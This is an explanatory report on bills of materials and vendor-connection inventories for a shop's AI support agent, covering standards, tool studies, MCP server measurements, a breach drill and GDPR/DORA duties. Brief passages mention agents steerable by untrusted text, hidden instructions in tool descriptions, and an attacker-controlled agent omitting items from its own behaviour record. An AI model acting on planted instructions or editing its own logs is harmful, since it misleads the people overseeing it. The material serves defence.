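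The group considered including an element for how much an AI system decides on its own, since this could help a company judge how damaging a compromise would be. It recognised that the element is important for security but left it out, noting that countries may handle this differently, for example through safety rules.

CISA published its update for all software on 29 July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. The update applies to AI software and online services but adds no elements specific to either. For AI, it refers readers to the G7 guidance.

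Neither document is binding. The G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory", and CISA says its elements create no new requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The furniture shop runs its agent for its own customers and doesn't sell it, so it probably isn't a manufacturer under that law, but it may still benefit if its suppliers are.

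### How complete the generated lists are

The largest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, covers models, not agents. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each through OWASP's bill-of-materials generator, which scores its own output out of 100.

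| Category | Points available | Average share filled in | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

This adds up to about 57 points, and deductions for missing fields bring the average to 54.3. The best lists scored 68.7. Even these scores are generous, because the required fields describe the file itself, such as its format and serial number, and the generator can fill them in without any information about the model.

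Almost every list had text in the model description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22%) had more than a placeholder there. About 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every list. It is very unlikely that none of nearly 98,000 model publishers wrote anything about intended use, so the generator probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. The study is good evidence that this tool produces lists with little information from public pages, but weaker evidence about what publishers disclose. The researchers also did not check whether the entries were true.

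*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) tested whether a proposed format has the right fields. At one multinational software company, the proposed fields covered everything on the internal checklists for developers and 60% of the fields in existing model cards. A format can therefore suit a company's needs well even if automatic tools fill in little of it.

SBOM generators also miss components in ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study in which generated SBOMs consistently contained fewer components than the records of the package manager for the Rust programming language. Bills of materials for AI systems have the same problem because these systems also contain ordinary packages.

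#### Agents and their tools

For agents, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, compared four generators on the source code of 100 projects. AgentFlow is their own tool.

| Generator | Components listed | Agents found | Links from an agent to a tool, MCP server or skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera AI-BOM | 3,615 | 0 | 0 |
| Drako Agent-BOM | 971 | 141 | 0 |
| Cisco AI-BOM | 141 | 17 | 0 |
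| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 403 |

Trusera's tool produced the longest list, but it was the least useful for this purpose because it reported mostly packages and models and found no agents. The links matter after a breach. If the shop had three agents and learned that its payment connector was compromised, a list without links would show that the connector was in the stack but not which agents could call it.

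AgentFlow found far more links, but a higher count doesn't mean that the links are correct or the list is complete. It handles only Python programs built with five common frameworks. The study excluded finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, so it didn't test the agents that load skills from ClawHub.

### Whether a list can keep up with an agent

A more basic objection, which better generators would not answer, is that any SBOM made at release is incomplete for an agent. An SBOM describes software at a particular moment, usually when a company builds or releases it. But an agent picks up tools and instructions while it runs, and its model runs on someone else's computers.

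| Part of the shop's stack | What a list made at release can record | What can change before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, in a fixed container image | Every package, with its version and hash | Nothing inside the image |
| Skill | A hash of its files | Packages and programs that it downloads |
| Remote connector | Its operator, address and current tool descriptions | The tools, their descriptions and the code behind them |
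| Hosted model | The provider and the model's name | The model's weights and filters, if the provider keeps the name |

The G7 guidance calls for a hash of each model, but authors should enter "unknown" if they have no access to the file, as the shop would have to do for any hosted model. They should also enter "unknown" if the producer doesn't supply a version number. A provider can promise that a dated model name always refers to the same weights, but its customers have no hash to check this with.

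Online services raise a similar problem even without AI. CISA wants a new SBOM for every version, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that the lists might overwhelm both senders and recipients. It suggests that customers could instead fetch snapshots through an API. This would help with a connector whose operator publishes snapshots, though a malicious operator could publish a false one.

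The objection is convincing for the skill and the remote connector, though not for the gateway. Even so, their entries have some value. After the Drift breach, a customer first needed to know whether it had ever connected Drift, regardless of version, so an old list would have been enough to start the search. With postmark-mcp, the version determined whether the connector had been copying mail, so an old list might have given the wrong answer.

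A company cannot conclude from an outdated list that it is safe. CycloneDX lets authors mark part of a list as complete, incomplete or unknown. The shop could mark its gateway's packages as complete and everything its skills download as unknown, so that nobody takes a search with no matches as proof that the shop is safe.

### Lists generated at run time

The usual reply is to make the list while the agent runs. Each time the shop's agent handled a ticket, the application could record the model name, the tools each connector offered, a hash of the tool descriptions, and the version of every package a skill loaded. To save space, it could store a new record only when something changed. If the shop learned on 5 December that a package was malicious, it could look up which runs had used the package and which credentials those runs could reach.

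*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) offers some evidence for this approach. Its system uses software agents to reconstruct the environment a program ran in, find dependencies that appeared during the run, and judge whether a known flaw is exploitable there. The paper reports that the system's records matched run-time dependencies more closely than those of established systems and made results easier to reproduce. The tests used analytical workloads, so they don't establish that the method works for a support agent whose tools run on other companies' servers.

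AgentFlow's mistakes also suggest that reading source code is not enough. The researchers used it to look for agents that untrusted text could steer into harmful actions. They inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine it should have caught. One reason for the misses was that some programs attach tools while running. Run-time records could catch such tools, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

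CycloneDX 2.0 would record an agent's declared and observed behaviour in the same format. Comparing the two could reveal that the agent called an unapproved tool. The agent may write the record of its own work, for a test suite or an outside assessor to verify. It would be safer for the application or gateway to write the record, because an attacker who controls the agent could leave things out.

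A run-time list also contains only what has already run. If the payment-dispute skill downloads an extra program only for refunds above $5,000, that program won't appear until a customer requests a refund that large. The shop therefore also needs the release list, which shows that the skill is installed and can download software.

Run-time records add less for the remote connector, because the shop still cannot see the connector's code. If the connector company changed its program overnight to keep a copy of every order number but didn't change the descriptions, the shop's records would look the same on both days.

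## An inventory of live vendor connections, worked through

A bill of materials lists the components an agent is built from. When a vendor announces a breach, the furniture shop also needs to know which credentials that vendor holds, what data it has received and how long it keeps that data. An inventory of live vendor connections records these facts for every company the agent's data reaches. Nobody can write one from memory, because engineers, administrators, other employees and vendors all create connections.

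### Where connections leave records

The shop can search six kinds of records, and each has gaps that another may fill.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant lists | Which apps may act in a service, for which users and with which scopes | API keys, saved passwords and grants in services nobody checked |
| Single sign-on records | Which products staff open with their work login | Products with their own login, and personal accounts |
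| Network logs | Which outside servers the company's machines contact | Traffic between two vendors, and staff using their own devices |
| Gateway logs | Which applications call which models, and how often | Model calls that bypass the gateway |
| Configuration files on staff computers | Local and remote MCP servers, and sometimes their credentials | Connectors set up inside a hosted assistant, and computers the company doesn't manage |
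| Purchasing records | Paid vendors, contract owners and renewal dates | Free plans, open-source software and new AI features in old products |

Grant lists are the best place to start, because an administrator can usually see an app's scopes and revoke its access on the same page. But each service has its own list, so an administrator who checked only Google's would miss one of the most powerful grants in the agent stack, the connector company's permission to read the shop's payment records. That grant appears in the customer database's list.

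Single sign-on lets staff open many products with one work login, and the login system records each product they open. Those records miss products that don't use single sign-on. According to The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), the companies studied for a 2026 report had about 1,280 outside products containing AI, and only about 282 of them (22%) used single sign-on. The article promotes Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling agents and so benefits if the gap looks large. The figure also counts a trial that one person abandoned the same as a tool the whole company relies on.

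Personal agents are harder to find. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an employee can connect one to work systems by approving an OAuth request, letting the agent's browser use saved passwords, creating an API key, or installing the agent on a laptop where it can read local files. A list of OAuth grants shows only the first of these routes. When an agent signs in with a saved password, the product records what looks like an ordinary login by the employee. The article reads as a vendor's view, and its list of routes is more useful than its prediction that nothing will stop employees from using them.

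Vendors can also add AI to a product the company already has. In August 2026, Salesforce launched Slack Code, which lets users of its messaging service Slack bring a coding agent into a conversation. The agent reads the discussion, writes code and proposes the change. A company that bought Slack years ago would see no new vendor in its purchasing records or new product in its sign-on records. To find features like this, someone has to reread the settings and release notes of products already in the inventory.

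### What outsiders can learn about a remote MCP server

A network log may identify the company that carries the traffic but not the one that runs the server. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured how often this could happen with remote MCP servers. The sample included all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts servers. The Smithery servers were the 50 most used, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 from much further down. Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection.

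Cloudflare's network carried 65 of those 76. Three other networks carried three each, and two carried one each. To express this as a single number, Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. It squares each network's share and adds the results:

(65/76)² + 3 × (3/76)² + 2 × (1/76)² ≈ 0.736

The index would be 1 if one network carried everything and 0.1 if ten networks had equal shares. Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. An outage at Cloudflare could therefore cut agents off from most of these servers at once.

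The sampling accounts for much of the high score. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers, and all 56 share one domain. If Cloudflare carried all of them, as seems likely, it carried only nine of the 20 from the official registry. The index for those 20 would be 0.275, just above the threshold. The data is from June 2025, and the market may have changed since.

For its inventory, the shop should log full server names, because internet addresses alone would show dozens of different connectors as Cloudflare. Cloudflare also relays traffic to servers elsewhere, so its address doesn't show where a connector company stores data.

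Sohail also tested what an outsider can learn about security before signing up. Of the 76 servers, 63 required a login before listing their tools, seven listed them to anyone, and six failed during the connection. On most servers, then, an outsider can't see what the tools do or check their descriptions for hidden instructions. The seven open servers all passed an automated check for such instructions, but they are too few to support a conclusion about the rest.

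Whether a server requires a login seems to depend largely on its host. Of the 56 Smithery servers, 53 required one, compared with only 10 of the 20 others. Sohail notes that this correlation may not be causal, since careful developers may prefer Smithery. The study suggests that companies ask each operator for a signed list of its tools before connecting.

A much larger survey found far more servers without a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines that index internet-connected machines and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or API key.

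Sohail found servers through directories where developers advertise them, while Zhou and colleagues also found servers that nobody had meant to publish. Most of the unauthenticated servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The shop's inventory should therefore include servers that its own engineers set up as experiments.

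Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found that 81 (68%) used a further grant to reach another company's service, as the shop's connector does. The share may differ elsewhere, because they had excluded duplicates, broken servers and those with restricted access, but it is still a good reason to ask every connector company which services it connects to. All 119 had at least one flaw in how they handled authentication, so recording in an inventory that a server requires a login is weak evidence that it is secure.

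### The support agent's inventory

Suppose the shop finishes its inventory on 4 December 2026. The gateway normally sends requests to OpenAI and switches to Anthropic if OpenAI is unavailable. The shop uses both under standard API terms, without zero data retention (ZDR). This example uses the documented retention periods for OpenAI, Anthropic and LangSmith. The other vendors and their terms are invented.

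The first half of the inventory covers what each component receives and which credentials are involved.

| Component | Operator | Sub-processors | Data received | Credential and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | The shop | None | Whole ticket and reply | Holds the shop's keys and tokens for the services it calls |
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | The shop | None | Every prompt and answer | Internal key for the application, plus stored keys for four model providers |
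| Main model and embeddings | OpenAI | On OpenAI's published list | Prompts, tool results and search text | API key for one project |
| Fallback model | Anthropic | On Anthropic's published list | The same prompts, when OpenAI is unavailable | API key for one workspace |
| Vector database | Search vendor | Cloud host | Passages from policies and old tickets, with their embeddings | API key that can read and change every record |
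| Payment connector | Connector company | Cloud host and error tracker | Order number, anything else the model puts in the call, and the payment history it returns | The shop's access token, limited to the lookup tool |
| Customer database | Database vendor | On the vendor's published list | Customer and payment records, and each lookup | The connector company's OAuth grant, which can read every customer's payments |
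| Payment-dispute skill | The shop, using an outside author's files | None known | The ticket | Any credential the application can reach |
| Tracing (LangSmith) | LangChain | Cloud host | Ticket, tool results and reply | API key for one workspace |

The second half covers how long each copy lasts and who is responsible for the entry.

| Component | Retention period and source | Setting that changes it | Internal owner | Date checked |
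|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | 90 days (the shop's deletion rule) | Deletion schedule | Head of support | 1 December |
| Gateway | 30 days of logs (the shop's configuration) | Log settings | Platform engineer | 1 December |
| Main model and embeddings | Abuse-monitoring log up to 30 days, saved responses at least 30 days (OpenAI's documentation) | `store` for saved responses, or ZDR | Platform engineer | 2 December |
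| Fallback model | Up to 30 days, with exceptions (Anthropic's documentation) | ZDR, where the model allows it | Platform engineer | 2 December |
| Vector database | Until the shop deletes it, then 30 days in backups (contract) | None | Platform engineer | 2 December |
| Payment connector | Unknown (the shop asked on 24 November) | Unknown | Head of support | 24 November |
| Customer database | Records while the account is open, access logs for one year (contract) | Deletion of single records | Finance manager | 3 December |
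| Payment-dispute skill | No storage of its own, but it may download other programs (engineer's review) | Sandbox and network limits | Support engineer | 3 December |
| Tracing (LangSmith) | 14 days, or up to 180 if an evaluator or rule extends it (LangChain's documentation) | Extension option on each evaluator or rule | Support engineer | 4 December |

The inventory gives each credential's name and scope but leaves out the secret, because including the secrets would make it as attractive to a thief as the gateway. The shop should also note where it stores each credential and who can revoke it.

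How far to trust a retention period depends on its source, and a contract is more reliable than a help page. The connector company hasn't answered the shop's question, so its entry is "unknown". A guess of 30 days would look just like a confirmed figure to someone reading the inventory during an emergency.

### A copy that outlives the shop's deletion rule

The entries for the support application and LangSmith conflict. The shop deletes tickets after 90 days, which is 1 March 2027 for a ticket that arrived on 1 December 2026. If an evaluator has extended the trace's retention, LangSmith may keep a full copy until 30 May. The customer's remark about her hospital stay would then remain in LangSmith for 90 days after the shop believed it was gone.

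The conflict would not have shown up if the engineer had entered only LangSmith's 14-day default. The shop can fix it by turning off the extension on that evaluator.

The vector database has a similar problem, because the text of any closed tickets the shop adds to the search index stays there until someone deletes it. The vendor then keeps backups for another 30 days, so the shop has to remove each ticket from the index by day 60 to meet its own 90-day rule.

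### A breach drill

A drill tests whether people can use the inventory under pressure. Suppose that on 7 December the head of support tells the team, for practice, that an intruder has had access to the connector company's servers since 20 November. The team has to list the affected credentials and data, then revoke access.

A search for the company's name finds two credentials. One is the shop's access token for calling the connector, and the other is the connector company's grant for the customer database. The shop's application never handles the grant, so a team that listed only the keys on its own server would miss it. The grant is far more dangerous than the token because it lets the connector company read every customer's payments.

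The team then works out what the intruder could have seen. The connector company may have kept the order numbers and remarks the agent sent it. Because its retention period is unknown, the team has to assume it kept all of them since the connection began. The intruder could also have used the grant to read payment records the agent never looked up. The team may later learn from the database vendor's access logs which records were read.

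The order of the next steps matters:

1. Save the evidence. Someone notes the grant's scopes, because they may disappear from the list after revocation, and exports the database's access logs. The team also stops traces from expiring. LangSmith will already have deleted ordinary traces from the first days of the intrusion. Revocation should not wait for a long export to finish.
2. Revoke the connector company's grant at the customer database. This cuts off the widest access, including for anyone with a stolen copy.
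3. Switch off the connector in the support application, so that the agent stops sending data to a compromised server. Staff handle refunds by hand in the meantime.
4. Revoke the shop's own token for the connector.
5. Replace any passwords or keys that appear in the exposed records.
6. Reconnect with new credentials only after the connector company has shown that the intruder is gone.

If the team began by revoking the shop's own token, a thief with the connector company's grant could still read the customer database, even though the agent's lookups would stop and the problem might appear solved. After each revocation, someone should check that the old credential no longer works.

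Reconnecting too early could give the intruder a new token. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift 16 days before the intrusion ended, according to its own dates.

The drill may also expose staffing problems. In this inventory, the finance manager owns the customer database. If only the finance manager can revoke a grant there, the second step will have to wait when they are on holiday. The shop should name a deputy and have that person revoke a real test grant during the drill.

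A second drill could simulate a breach at the error-tracking service the connector company uses. The shop would find the service in the sub-processor column but would have no credential to revoke. It could only ask the connector company what it had sent to the service, and switch off the connector until the company answered.

### What European law already requires

Two EU laws require some companies to keep parts of this inventory. Article 30 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires organisations to record how they process personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's columns.

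| Inventory column | GDPR Article 30 record | DORA register |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Categories of recipients | Legal name and official identifier |
| Sub-processors | Categories of recipients | Mainly those that underpin critical or important functions |
| Data received | Categories of personal data | Whether the provider stores data, in which country, and how sensitive it is |
| Credential and scope | Only a general description of security measures, where possible | No column |
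| Retention period | Planned time limits for erasure, where possible | No column |
| Date checked | Not required | Date of the last audit, for services supporting critical functions |

Under Article 30, the shop could list its vendors as "IT service providers" without naming the connector company, and give 90 days as the planned limit for keeping tickets without mentioning the copy that LangSmith keeps for longer. Vendors that process data for others must also keep a record, but it doesn't have to include retention periods.

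As adopted in 2016, Article 30 exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is more than occasional. A small shop that answers European customers every day would therefore need a record. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted to raise the threshold to 1,000 employees while keeping duties for high-risk processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) explains that the change is part of a package that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still formally adopt. If the package is adopted, a smaller company may have less paperwork, but it will still need the inventory when a vendor announces a breach.

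DORA's register is more detailed. It gives each provider a rank, with 1 for a company the bank contracts with directly, 2 for that company's subcontractor, and so on. If a bank used the shop's support agent, it could use these ranks to trace a service through several companies.

But the register is designed mainly to show what would happen if a service stopped. Banks have to list subcontractors chiefly when their failure would harm the security or continuity of a critical or important function. For services that don't support such functions, banks can also leave out whether the provider stores data. An agent can work without its tracing vendor, so a bank might judge tracing unimportant and leave that entry blank, even though the vendor holds the fullest copy of each conversation.

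Even a complete entry gives little information about how long data is kept. The register records whether a service stores data "even temporarily", so the answer is "yes" for both a one-day cache and a permanent archive. Because the register covers contracts, an employee's personal sign-up for a tool like Context.ai might never appear there. The European Commission lets companies add information for their own risk management, so a bank could add columns for credentials and retention periods instead of keeping a second list.

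### Notice of new sub-processors

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a vendor processing personal data for a customer needs the customer's written permission to bring in another processor. The customer can give specific permission for each new processor, or general permission, which requires the vendor to announce intended changes and give the customer a chance to object.

The law doesn't set a number of days for this notice, so the shop has to check each contract. The law also gives customers a chance to object but doesn't specify what happens if the vendor goes ahead anyway. A customer that wants the right to leave without penalty should get that in the contract.

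The vendor must impose the same data-protection duties on the new company and remains fully liable to the customer if that company fails to meet them. When a contract ends, the vendor must delete or return the personal data, as the customer chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The shop should therefore keep a former vendor in the inventory until it has confirmation of deletion and has revoked the vendor's credentials.

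These notices cover only part of the agent stack. A vendor may have no new sub-processor to announce if its new AI feature uses a company already on its sub-processor list. The shop would get no notice about an employee's personal AI account, because no contract with the shop covers it. A downloaded skill's author doesn't process data for the shop, and so owes it no notice if the skill starts using a new service.

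### Why entries go stale

Vendors change their terms more often than most companies review them. An entry for LangSmith checked on 1 September 2026 was out of date two weeks later, when the maximum retention period changed. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*, financial companies must submit DORA registers to the authorities at least yearly. They must also review the registers regularly and correct errors promptly. A company that reviewed its connections only for the yearly report could connect a tool in February, stop using it in May and leave its access grant open without ever listing the tool.

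Software can do some of the checking. The shop could export its grant lists every week and have a program report any new apps or wider scopes. The program could also check each connector's tool descriptions for changes. A person would still have to look into each difference, but most weeks there would probably be few.

Retention periods take more work to check because many appear only in contracts and help pages. The shop could recheck them every three months and whenever a contract comes up for renewal or a vendor announces a change. Those announcements should go to a shared mailbox, because if they go only to the engineer who opened the account, the shop may stop seeing them when that engineer leaves.
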